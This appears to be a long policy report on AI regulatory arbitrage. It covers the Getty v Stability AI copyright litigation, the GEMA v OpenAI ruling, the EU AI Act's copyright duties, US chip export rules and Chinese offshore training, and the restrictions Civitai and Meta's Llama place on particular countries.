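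The government's impact assessment gave it two reasons to hesitate. It found that existing law could continue to constrain the training of competitive general-purpose models in the UK, according to EM Law (2026). But it also raised concerns about requiring licences in all cases, including for models trained abroad. Current law gives developers a strong legal reason to do the copying for training outside the UK, and the first British trial over a generative model showed that this can work well.

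### Getty's claims and the missing British copy

Getty Images, which licenses photographs and video, sued Stability AI, the London company behind Stable Diffusion, in January 2023. Its claim covered the model's training, the images it produced, the model itself, and Getty's trade marks. Getty alleged that developers had used 7.3 million of its works to create version 1 of Stable Diffusion and 4.4 million to create version 2, according to *Stability AI defeats Getty Images’ copyright claims* by Bird & Bird, Stability's lawyers.

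Stability answered that the training had taken place outside the UK, and that Getty was suing only on its British rights. The published description of version 1 supports Stability's account of where training took place, listing Amazon's cloud as the computing provider and the eastern United States as the region. Getty had no direct evidence of copying in Britain, so it asked the court to infer that some had occurred there because Stability was a British company with developers working in the country. In 2023 the judge, Joanna Smith, let that claim go to trial.

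The evidence did not support this inference. Seven weeks before the trial, Getty tried to add a 28-page account of where the model had been developed, and the judge refused to admit all of it because it came too late. Stability's witnesses then testified that nobody had downloaded training datasets onto UK computers or servers, according to Milbank's *Getty v Stability AI*. Getty had dropped the training claim by closing submissions in June 2025. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* records that Getty accepted there was no evidence of training in the UK.

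Getty's concession left the legality of the training undecided. In a later ruling on the form of the order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the High Court dismissed the abandoned claims but required the order to state that Getty had pursued them up to closing submissions and then dropped them. The judge wanted to prevent anyone, in the UK or elsewhere, from suggesting that she had ruled on them. She also did not decide whether an engineer in London who starts a download onto an American server makes a copy in Britain, a question that matters to companies with staff in one country and machines in another.

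The judge wrote that Getty might still be able to bring its training claim "in the jurisdiction where the Model was in fact trained" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty had already sued in the United States, first in Delaware and then, from August 2025, in California. Stability can argue fair use there, a defence that British law does not offer. The location of the servers therefore affected both which court could hear the claim and which defences Stability could use.

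Getty also dropped its copyright claim over the model's outputs, which had shrunk to 13 works. Its trade mark claim did better because it depended on what British users saw. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes produced pictures with distorted watermarks from Getty or its iStock brand, and the judge concluded that at least one user in the UK had probably generated one. She found infringement in three examples but called her findings "extremely limited". She ordered Getty to pay 69.4% of Stability's costs, including almost £4.4 million on account, according to Popple and Acton of the law firm Taylor Wessing.

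### The argument that importing the weights infringed copyright

Getty's remaining copyright claim concerned the model's weights. British law separates primary infringement, such as making a copy, from secondary infringement, which covers later dealings with that copy. For example, someone who knowingly imports pirated DVDs commits secondary infringement even if the DVDs were copied abroad. Sections 22 and 23 of the 1988 Act forbid importing, selling or distributing an "article" that is an "infringing copy" if the person knows or has reason to believe that it is one.

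Under section 27(3), an article made abroad is an infringing copy if somebody has imported it, or proposes to, and "its making in the United Kingdom" would have infringed copyright. The court applies British law as if the article had been made in Britain. This is an old legislative answer to arbitrage, since it stops a trader from making copies in a country with weaker copyright and shipping them to British customers. Getty argued that the same rule should apply to a model. Stable Diffusion could not have been made without copying Getty's pictures, it said, so training it in Britain would have infringed copyright, and the imported weights were therefore an infringing copy.

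In the judgment of 4 November 2025 (2025 EWHC 2863 (Ch)), the judge accepted the first part of this argument, holding that an article can be intangible, so a file of weights can be one. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* adds that she treated offering the weights to British users for download as importation. Latham & Watkins' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the ruling on intangible articles appears to depart from EU copyright principles. The judge also found that Stability was not responsible for the release of version 1 through the pages of CompVis, a research group at a Munich university, so those weights were outside the claim.

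Getty lost because the judge held that an "infringing copy" must be a copy or have contained one at some point. She relied on Sony v Ball, an earlier case about pirated PlayStation games, as authority that an article becomes an infringing copy when a work is reproduced in it and stops being one when the copy is gone. She found that the model weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" and that the copies Stability had kept on other machines during development were irrelevant.

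Barry Sookman's *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (2025) reproduces expert evidence from the case. Thomas Brox, a computer scientist, explained that the model learns the statistics of patterns that go with words in the captions. He noted that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes when downloaded, while the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file. The dataset is about 64,000 times larger than the file and contains more than five billion images, so the file has less than one byte per image.

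The calculation shows that the weights cannot hold every picture, but they could still hold some. In 2023 researchers led by Nicholas Carlini generated 175 million pictures with an early Stable Diffusion model, using captions from the images most often duplicated in its training data, and found about a hundred near-copies of training images. The judge did not have to consider this possibility because Getty accepted that the weights contained no copies of its works.

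In a hypothetical case, a publisher in Ohio photocopies 500 British cookbooks without permission, counts how often each recipe uses butter, and prints a table of the results, which a shop in Leeds imports. On Getty's reading, the table could be an infringing copy because making it in Leeds would have involved unlawful photocopying, but on the judge's reading it could not, because it contains no recipe.

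### The appeal

In December 2025, the judge gave Getty permission to appeal. She said the appeal had "a real prospect of success" and raised a new question of interpretation that could affect software in general.

Getty's best argument is based on the wording of section 27(3), which concerns the making of the article and nowhere requires the article to contain a copy. According to Popple and Acton, Getty argues that the judge imported that requirement from section 17, which defines copying, and that she looked only at the finished weights when section 27(3) concerns how they were made. Another argument, based on purpose, is that a rule against offshore copying should not fail because the copier deletes its copies before shipping the product.

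However, Getty's reading has no obvious limit. Popple and Acton point out that it could make an article infringing if an infringing work had helped at any stage of its production, which might expose third parties to liability even if they had no part in the copying. The shop in Leeds would have to consider how the publisher did its research. The knowledge requirement reduces that risk but does not remove it, because a copyright owner can write to the shop and tell it about the infringement.

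Stability is contesting a different part of the judgment. It asked the Court of Appeal to reject the finding that intangible weights can be an "article" and the related findings on importation, according to *Getty诉Stability AI版权案二审焦点在模型权重* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site ITBear. The court heard the case on 11 and 12 November 2026, reserved judgment, and had published no decision by 3 December.

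If the Court of Appeal limits "article" to physical objects, Getty loses, and so would a future claimant who could prove that a downloaded model did contain its works. If the court upholds the judge's reasoning in full, that future claimant could still succeed. If Getty wins on the meaning of "infringing copy", the court would still have to decide whether making the model in the UK would have infringed, as Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects* notes. No court has decided that question, though the narrowness of the British exception may suggest that it would have.

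The wider dispute is over offshore training, which lets a developer use works it would have to license in Britain and then compete in the British market with the photographers and musicians whose work it used. The BPI, the trade body for British record companies, has pressed this concern. Ives, Houston and Barker, in *Mining the copyright aspects of Getty Images v Stability AI*, also suggest that the ruling may encourage companies to train abroad and enter the British market afterwards. According to Mondaq's *House of Lords Committee endorses licensing first approach to AI and copyright*, the committee questioned whether a licensing system could cover models that developers train in permissive countries and then deploy in the UK.

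### Why a foreign server could still be outside the rule

Even a complete victory for Getty might cover only downloaded models. The judge treated downloading Stable Diffusion's weights to a British computer as importation. When someone in Britain uses the model through a website, the weights stay on a server abroad and only the picture is sent back. Law360 reports that the judge did not extend her finding to DreamStudio, Stability's online service. Popple and Acton conclude that the online version would presumably not infringe, which would give Stability a way around an adverse ruling.

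| How a British customer gets a model trained abroad | Under the 2025 judgment | If Getty wins on "infringing copy" |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads the weights | The weights count as imported, but are not an infringing copy | Secondary infringement is possible, if the supplier had the required knowledge |
| Uses a British company's service, which runs the weights on a server in London | Same result | The company may be liable for possessing or importing an infringing copy in the course of business |
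| Sends prompts to a server in Virginia | Nobody has imported the weights | Probably still no importation, so the owner must sue over the outputs |

This would be odd, because a developer that publishes its weights could be liable for importing them, while a competitor that trained on the same pictures but keeps its model private would not be. It would also encourage arbitrage at the inference stage, since a company could train in one country, serve from another and send British customers only the outputs, with slightly longer delays.

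Some customers would not accept that arrangement. A hospital that has to keep patient records in the UK needs the computing done there, so its supplier would have to bring the weights into the country. Getty could also argue that the online service amounts to distributing the model, but would struggle to say what British users had received. A claim over outputs remains possible for either type of service, but the claimant has to show that a particular picture reproduces a substantial part of a particular work, and Getty abandoned its claim of this kind.

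### Munich: song lyrics inside the weights

On 11 November 2025, one week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court decided a case in which the claimant did show that a model had retained its works. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. Simple prompts had led OpenAI's chatbot to produce large parts of the lyrics.

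OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts and only reflect what they learned from the training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for the outputs because they write the prompts. The court rejected both arguments. It held that the lyrics were fixed in the weights, because simple prompts could reproduce them, and that a copy spread over many numerical values is still a reproduction. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the company chose the training data and ran the model, and the prompts were too simple for users to count as authors of the result.

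The court held that the data mining exception did not protect OpenAI. The exception can cover copies that a developer makes while preparing and analysing training data, but a copy that remains in the finished model does not serve the analysis and needs separate permission. Ordinary training therefore remains lawful in Germany if the developer respects opt-outs, but the developer can be liable for works the model memorises. The decision came from a court of first instance and was open to appeal.

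The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. The London judge had an admission that Stable Diffusion contained no copies of Getty's works, while the Munich court had outputs that reproduced lyrics. The legal tests also differed. The German court asked whether OpenAI had reproduced a work in any form, while the English judge asked whether an imported article was an infringing copy, a test the article would meet if it had at some point contained a copy. A British songwriter who could prove what GEMA proved might therefore succeed under section 27(3) without any change in the law, at least against someone who supplies the weights for download.

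Memorisation also makes the training site less important. Copies that exist only during training stay in the country where the developer made them, but a copy inside the weights goes wherever the weights go, so somebody may be infringing wherever a server or laptop stores the model. Training in Japan would not protect a developer from this, although if the model ran only on American servers, European claimants would have to base their claims mostly on its outputs.

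The EU's highest court may settle some of this. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable for answers from its Gemini chatbot that infringe copyright in news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, though the adviser's opinion does not bind the judges. Copyright liability for outputs is the hardest kind to avoid by moving operations abroad, because an answer shown in Budapest has some connection with Hungary wherever the model runs.

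### The AI Act's copyright policy

The EU has also tried to regulate training itself, through the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models placed on the EU market. Article 53(1)(c) requires their providers to adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including by identifying and respecting the opt-outs that owners have made under the 2019 directive. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's paperwork but not from this duty. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

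Recital 106 extends the idea to foreign training. Any provider placing a model on the EU market should comply, "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" of training take place. The stated reason is to prevent providers from gaining a competitive advantage in the EU by working to lower copyright standards elsewhere. The company behind the hypothetical image generator would have to respect a French photographer's opt-out even though it downloaded her pictures in Malaysia.

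Critics object that a recital cannot extend the duty to training abroad. The Court of Justice has long held that the preamble of an EU law has no binding force and cannot justify departing from the law's articles, and the words "regardless of the jurisdiction" appear only in the preamble. Article 53 requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which does not govern copying in Virginia. A reservation under the 2019 directive takes a work out of an exception to the European reproduction right, so it has no effect where that right does not apply. On this reading, a company that did all its copying in the United States satisfies the duty as far as training is concerned, because that copying could not breach EU copyright law.

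One answer is that Article 53 sets a condition for selling a product in the EU and does not make foreign copying an infringement. The EU has set such conditions before, based on conduct that was lawful where it took place. Its cosmetics rules restrict the sale of products tested on animals, and in 2016 the Court of Justice held that they could exclude a product whose safety case relied on animal tests done outside the EU to satisfy foreign laws. Unlike copyright, such a rule is not meant to govern what happened abroad, so the seller can test on animals or ignore an opt-out as long as it sells the result elsewhere.

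That case establishes that the EU has the power to make such a rule, but the cosmetics regulation placed its ban in an article rather than a recital. Defenders of the recital therefore also need an argument from the text of the AI Act, and they have a fairly good one. Article 53 requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs and sets no territorial limit, while Article 2 applies the Act to providers wherever they are established. The wording is open, and courts use recitals to interpret open wording. The critics' reading would also mean that the duty had little effect on models trained in the United States, which include most of the leading Western ones.

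The critics can reply that the legislature put "regardless of the jurisdiction" in a recital instead of a binding article. In early 2026 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee called for EU copyright law to apply to every generative model on the EU market, wherever its developer trained it, which suggests some doubt that the law already does so. The defenders still seem to have the better case on the narrower question of the copyright policy, because requiring a provider to respect opt-outs is different from making it liable for copyright infringement.

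That difference limits what a copyright owner gains. If a provider ignores a photographer's opt-out while training in Virginia, the Commission may fine it under the AI Act, but the Act gives her no right to damages. She would have to persuade the Commission to act, or find copying in Europe to sue over. A provider that complies owes her nothing for training on pictures for which she had not opted out.

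The details of the policy come largely from a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Signatories commit to obey robots.txt, not to circumvent paywalls, to exclude known piracy sites from their crawling, and to take measures against infringing outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety chapter, complaining that other parts, including those on copyright, went too far. A company that does not sign must show in another way that it meets the legal duty.

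Enforcement also depends on knowing what a developer used for training. Article 53(1)(d) requires providers to publish a summary of their training content, and under the Commission's template they must list the main internet domains from which they collected data. A photographer can check whether the list includes a site that carried her work, but the summary does not identify individual pictures. She also cannot reliably tell from it whether a crawler read her opt-out before copying her work.

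### Has copyright changed where anyone trains?

There is little evidence that any developer chose a training site because of copyright. The Getty case comes closest, since training outside the UK defeated the main claim. But the trial did not establish that Stability trained abroad because of copyright, and a young company that needed thousands of chips in 2022 had reasons unrelated to copyright to rent them from Amazon in the United States. Mishcon de Reya notes that most models used in the UK are trained elsewhere, typically in the US. Copyright could explain this, but so could the availability of chips, capital and engineers.

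The British impact assessment is more direct, identifying copyright as a possible constraint on training in the UK. This is an opinion about what the law may discourage, and the assessment does not document a company that left. The same applies to lawyers' predictions after the judgment. Mills & Reeve's *Getty Images v Stability AI arguments on infringement of copyright* (2025), for example, warns that the judgment could discourage training in the UK.

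Some evidence suggests that copyright does not determine where companies train. If it did, Japan and Singapore should have attracted more of the largest training runs, since both offer commercial developers a clear statutory exception. Instead, the leading American companies train mainly at home, where the law is unsettled and Anthropic's settlement cost $1.5 billion. Chinese developers have moved training runs to south-east Asia, but they did so to get access to chips.

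Copyright probably has more influence on smaller decisions, such as where to download and store the data. These decisions are easy to change. A 220-terabyte dataset takes about two days to transfer over a ten-gigabit-per-second connection, and a company can forbid its London staff to keep copies without moving any chips. Stability's evidence that no training data had reached British machines helped it more in court than any argument about the nature of AI models. A company that adopted such a rule on legal advice would have little reason to announce it, so this kind of arbitrage could be common without leaving much public evidence.

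## Chinese developers training on chips outside China

Chinese companies are the clearest case of developers who moved training abroad because of a law, an American one that restricted the sale of chips. The move was unrelated to rules on what models may generate or whose works they may be trained on.

### Why renting stayed possible

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the largest maker of these chips, designed slower versions for Chinese customers, and a year later BIS widened the controls to cover them. In April 2025 BIS also began requiring a licence for the H20, which Nvidia had built to comply with the 2023 limits. BIS has sometimes loosened the controls. In January 2026 it agreed to consider sales of the stronger H200 to China case by case,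 with a 25% tariff and a cap on volume, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*.

A Chinese company cannot avoid the controls by buying through a foreign subsidiary. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has covered companies headquartered in China wherever they are located, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

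BIS had long treated renting out computing time as a service, not an export, so a Malaysian company could buy Nvidia servers, install them in Johor and lease them to a customer in Hangzhou. The customer's engineers could log in from China, train a model and copy the weights home. No chip entered China or belonged to a Chinese company. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would have limited how many chips such operators could buy, but the Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule.

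### Who went where

The Irish Times's 2025 report on Alibaba and ByteDance dated the steady rise in offshore training to the H20 restriction that April. But the Financial Times had already reported in January that ByteDance planned to spend about $6.8 billion abroad that year on training capacity with Nvidia chips, more than the $5.5 billion it had budgeted for chips in China.

Four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in March 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives, The Wall Street Journal reported. Their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers there and wanted to train a model on data it had prepared in China. The Journal also reported that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for roughly $100 million and installed them in Jakarta for a Shanghai customer, INF Tech. In Malaysia, Alibaba also used an intermediary, Speedmatrix, which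 ran Nvidia chips for it at a Johor data centre belonging to the Malaysian group YTL, according to a New York Times report cited by The Business Times.

Some developers, such as DeepSeek, which had stockpiled Nvidia chips before the controls tightened, still trained in China. Chinese law also restricts the export of personal data, so a company that adapts a model to a Chinese client's records generally has to do so in China.

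### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule against these rentals on 19 November 2026. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing controls. In January the House of Representatives had voted 369 to 22 for a bill to regulate remote access itself, but the rule regulates the chips instead.

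Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers the covered chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent with headquarters, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) sets out the details:

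- The threshold is 12 million points of "total processing performance", added up across one data centre or several linked ones. An operator therefore cannot stay below it by spreading Chinese customers over connected sites.
- The duty follows the chip after the first sale. If a Malaysian operator bought servers for local banks and later switches them to a Chinese customer above the threshold, the change of use needs a licence.
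- Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".
- Any sale of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil needs a licence, whoever the customers are, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States.

A chip's processing performance is roughly its top speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs almost 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it about 15,800 points, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their top 16-bit speed, they would need more than a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. Within the limit, a Chinese company can still rent enough chips to adapt an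 existing model or train a small one. The Jakarta cluster has about seven times the processing performance the limit allows.

Commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a shop or social network shows its users, are exempt. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this on the ground that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption matters a great deal to Alibaba and ByteDance, whose main businesses depend on recommendations. It also creates a problem for the data centre, which has to know whether a customer's chips are ranking videos or training a language model.

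BIS cannot easily fine a company in Johor that keeps its money and staff in Malaysia, but it can cut the company off from future Nvidia chips, which a data centre will soon need. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter chip licensing. These powers give Washington leverage over foreign operators of a kind that European regulators lack when they try to enforce content or copyright rules abroad.

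A Chinese developer cannot avoid the duty by moving its training run again, because the duty applies worldwide and depends on where the customer has its headquarters. It could instead use chips outside American control, stay under the threshold or conceal who the customer is. The rule does not cover the finished model. At the same time, BIS formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its unenforced control on exporting certain model weights, so a company that trains abroad under a licence can still copy the weights to China.

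The rule is open to comment until 19 January 2027 and may change. In it, BIS also makes statements about the legal status of earlier rentals to Chinese companies, and Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures two days before the rule took effect, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

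### What the companies stand to lose

The Business Times quotes unnamed people familiar with the matter for Moonshot's expectation that the gap between its major releases would grow from six months to a year or more. The estimate assumes that the company loses all its overseas computing, although the rule allows for licences and small rentals. Moonshot also has an interest in how Washington and Beijing judge the damage. Even so, this is the best available estimate of how much one developer gains from offshore training.

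Z.AI, another Chinese developer, missed its planned November release of a model with roughly three trillion parameters. One of the newspaper's sources attributed part of the delay to American companies' defences against distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The chip rule could further delay the release, into 2027. Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on a model a quarter the size of the planned one, and said that a new design let it match much larger models. A chip shortage can therefore lead a developer to change its model as well as where it trains it.

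The rule has also affected data centres in the region. The newspaper reported that some were approaching American customers to replace Chinese demand. The price of renting Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November, although a single month's fall may have other causes.

### Do strict rules drive developers abroad?

AI companies often predict that regulation affects where developers train their models. In its response to the British government's copyright consultation, *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* (2025), OpenAI said that developers decide where to train according to "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". It warned that complex requirements would give them a reason to train elsewhere, and that researchers would follow the training. It also said American fair use had made its own investment in the United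 States possible.

In a separate submission to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI (2025) used the phrase "regulatory arbitrage" to argue that China benefits when individual American states pass AI laws, because a state can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This can happen without any company relocating. Gilad Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* uses the phrase to predict that development will shift to places with minimal oversight, which is closer to what OpenAI told the British government.

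Abiri replies that well-designed rules place little burden on companies and can speed them up. He draws on the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's lag in technology mainly to shallow and fragmented capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets. He also cites a British scheme that let financial startups test products under supervision. Its successful participants attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers, but the regulator chose who took part, so stronger companies may account for some of that gap. Bradford's argument is more relevant to AI, but it explains where technology companies grow, not where they train their models.

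OpenAI gave the British government no example of a developer that had moved training because of regulation, and its own history weakens the claim about staff. It told the government that the UK had been its first choice for an international office in 2023, partly for the engineers. British law already restricted commercial training without a licence, but researchers in London can work on a model that trains in America, just as the Chinese companies kept their engineers at home while the chips ran in Malaysia. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said that it had no such plans, and it stayed.

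China is a harder test because its rules on generative AI are strict. Since 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, and Baidu waited about six months to release its chatbot, according to research that Abiri cites. Baidu could not have avoided the wait by training abroad, because the assessment applies to services offered in China. The lack of an exodus from China is therefore weak evidence that developers tolerate strict rules in general.

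### Where the computing capacity is

In 2025 researchers led by Konstantin Pilz estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance in their dataset of AI supercomputers, and China 15%. The dataset covered only 10 to 20% of the world total. Abiri cites a ratio of about ten to one in AI computing between the United States and China, and private AI investment in 2024 of $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China.

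Chinese companies had the electricity, engineers and money for large training runs at home, but not enough of the best chips. Malaysia and Indonesia could import those chips. Electricity alone does not explain why Chinese companies trained abroad, since China was adding far more of it than the United States. In another submission to the White House, in October 2025, OpenAI (2025) complained that the United States had added only 51 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, against China's 429.

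American developers have had easier access to chips than Chinese developers and have chosen sites mostly by how soon they could get power and a building. Elon Musk's xAI put its Colossus cluster in a disused appliance factory in Memphis and had the first 100,000 chips running in 122 days. By 2025 the cluster held 200,000 chips, had cost about $7 billion and drew around 300 megawatts, according to Pilz's group.

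### How large the incentive has to be

Renting 10,000 B300 chips for 90 days at $7.19 per chip-hour costs about $155 million. The fall in the rental price during November alone would save the developer $11 million, many times the €400,000 that some estimates give for making one AI system comply with the EU AI Act. A developer looking for the cheapest place to train would therefore care far more about chip prices than about compliance costs of that size.

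Anthropic's settlement over pirated books came to nearly ten times the price of this hypothetical training run. But Anthropic could have avoided the claim by buying the books, which would have cost much less than moving abroad. Chinese companies had no similar remedy for the export controls, because they could not get enough of the best chips in China by paying more or changing how they worked. If Moonshot trained only in China, it would fall another half a year behind with each major release.

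A copyright law that made licences impossible to obtain, or a ban on training above a certain size, could create a comparable incentive to train abroad. The developer would need a country that allowed the training run and had the chips for it. Since November 2026, whether a country has the chips has depended partly on the US government, including for developers that have never operated in the United States.

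## Hosts of open models that leave a country: Civitai and Meta's Llama

American controls on chips greatly affected Chinese developers because chips are scarce and hard to move. A finished model is a file, so a company that offers it for download has little control over where it ends up. The company can still refuse to deal with particular countries, as two American companies have done. Civitai, a site where people share image models, blocked British users, and Meta withheld some of its Llama models from European developers.

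### What a model-sharing site stores

Hugging Face and Civitai store model weights that users upload, and visitors can download the files and run them on their own computers. Some files are base models, which are complete image generators such as Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux (released in August 2024). Others are small add-ons that adapt a base model to one person, character or drawing style.

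Most add-ons that imitate real people use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. One layer of a model contains a large table of numbers, W. The maker of the add-on leaves W unchanged and trains two narrow tables, B and A, so that the adapted layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they hold about 131,000 in total, less than 1% as many. The add-on does nothing without its base model, but making it takes little data or computing power. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found makers who had used as few as 20 photographs of a person, and a video tutorial that promised a result in 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

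Safe harbours fit a site that hosts model files much better than they fit a chatbot operator, because the host only distributes files that users upload. The downloader's computer makes the picture, and the host sees neither the prompt nor the result. The protection does not cover work that the host does itself, so Civitai is in much the same position as a chatbot operator when it lets users generate pictures on its servers.

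Most laws on fake nudes also apply to images, not to an add-on that imitates an actress. Until lawmakers began to write offences about tools, a regulator who objected to such an add-on had to find another rule that it broke.

### The Oxford study of deepfake models

To find out how many of these files the public could download, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute collected the records of every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity", up to December 2024. They found 34,439 models, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since the site opened in November 2022. Four-fifths of the models were LoRA add-ons. An initial check showed that almost all of the models were meant to produce realistic pictures of identifiable people, so the researchers counted the whole tag as deepfake models.

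Some of the people imitated were barely public figures, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 97 imitated women. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared just one. Money does not seem to have been the main motive, since tips for all the models came to roughly $1,500.

The researchers then read the names and descriptions of 15,349 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on both sites and labelled each by hand. Just over 2,000 were deepfake models, and 96% of those imitated women.

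| Site | Stable Diffusion models that imitate real people | Flux models that imitate real people |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) |
| Civitai | 799 of 7,119 (11%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

The two rows are not strictly comparable, because the researchers used a different cut-off on each site to exclude rarely used models, and on Civitai they counted only LoRA files. Even so, the difference between the sites is large.

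The number of these models that people used for sexual images is harder to determine. The researchers did not run any of them, for ethical reasons, so they judged each model's purpose from its labels. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" but only 77 "nude" and 46 "nsfw" (not safe for work). They had reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai prohibited suggestive depictions of real people. Downloads are also a poor measure of use, since one person may never open the file and another may make thousands of pictures with it. The count misses models that people share privately.

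Hawkins and colleagues blame part of the supply on the sites' policies. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people shown, but had not removed almost 200 such models. Civitai's rules covered the displayed pictures but not the models themselves, so an uploader could comply by advertising a model with a clothed portrait. The site was much stricter about children. The researchers found no model there for making photorealistic images of minors, and Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images. The researchers conclude that takedowns work when a host looks for the files itself, and they suggest that hosts require evidence of consent and ban repeat offenders.

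### Payment companies, then the British block

Payment companies changed Civitai's behaviour before any regulator did. In May 2025 its card processor stopped serving it because the site allowed sexually explicit generated images. Later that month Civitai banned models and images of real people. It told users that the specialist payment firms it was negotiating with required the change, and also cited new laws, including the American Take It Down Act. The ban applied worldwide and covered the whole category the Oxford researchers had counted.

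Two months later Civitai blocked the UK. *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, a Slashdot post by the user Shakes Fist, reproduces the company's announcement in full. Access ended at 11:59 pm UTC on 24 July 2025, just as the Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took effect. Civitai said that complying would require two risk assessments, continuing paperwork, age checks and more moderation. It said the law ran to more than 250 pages, with over 3,000 pages of guidance, and estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and "tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees". It also feared heavy fines and criminal liability for its managers. It said it could not hide because it had already met several times with officials from the Home Office, the British interior ministry.

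These reasons are plausible for a small company, though the announcement overstated some of them. Civitai mentioned "biometric ID checks", but Ofcom also accepts other methods, such as credit card checks. Civitai's example of the new fines, £1.05 million against OnlyFans, was imposed under older rules for video-sharing platforms because OnlyFans had given Ofcom inaccurate information. Civitai also wrote more about paperwork than about the material that concerned the authorities.

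Civitai gave up its British users, so it did not practise arbitrage in the strict sense. But unless those users brought in a lot of money, it had little reason to pay for compliance and still risk a fine.

The block kept few files from determined users. Civitai stayed open in other countries, so British users could still reach it through a VPN, a service that makes a visitor appear to be elsewhere. They could use Hugging Face without one. The worldwide ban on models of real people didn't keep all of those models offline either. The news site 404 Media reported in July 2025 that users had copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Both measures probably put off casual users, for whom a searchable catalogue matters most, but nobody seems to have measured how many.

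### Meta's licence for Llama

Meta restricted its models through the licence. In July 2024 it said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, in the EU. It cited "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to The Decoder's *Meta's future open source AI models won't launch in the EU*. The immediate dispute was over privacy law. *Meta Withholds Models From Europe* reports that EU regulators had said Meta might be breaking it by training on data from its social networks. Europeans could still use the text-only Llama 3.1, which Meta released the same month.

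The restriction first appeared with Llama 3.2 in September 2024. The main licence grants "worldwide" rights to use and copy the weights, but Meta's acceptable use policy withdraws those rights for multimodal models from individuals domiciled in the EU and from any "company with a principal place of business in" the EU. AboutCode, a database of software licences, has the same wording for Llama 4, which came out in April 2025. The released Llama 4 models were all multimodal, so developers in the EU had no rights to use any of them.

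The clause depends on where the developer is based, not where the model is used. Meta explains in its answers to developers that a company based outside the EU may build a product on the models and distribute it within the EU, and that European customers may use it. A start-up in Boston can therefore sell a Llama 4 service in Paris, but a company based in Paris may not build one. The clause does not mention Switzerland, Norway or the UK.

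Meta excludes European developers from Llama but expressly allows products built on it to reach European users, which makes the exclusion an odd defence against European regulation. It may not work against the AI Act either. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer can keep a general-purpose model off the EU market by clearly excluding the EU, and a company that then builds the model into a product sold there takes on the developer's duties. Meta would have difficulty claiming a clear exclusion because it expressly allows such products.

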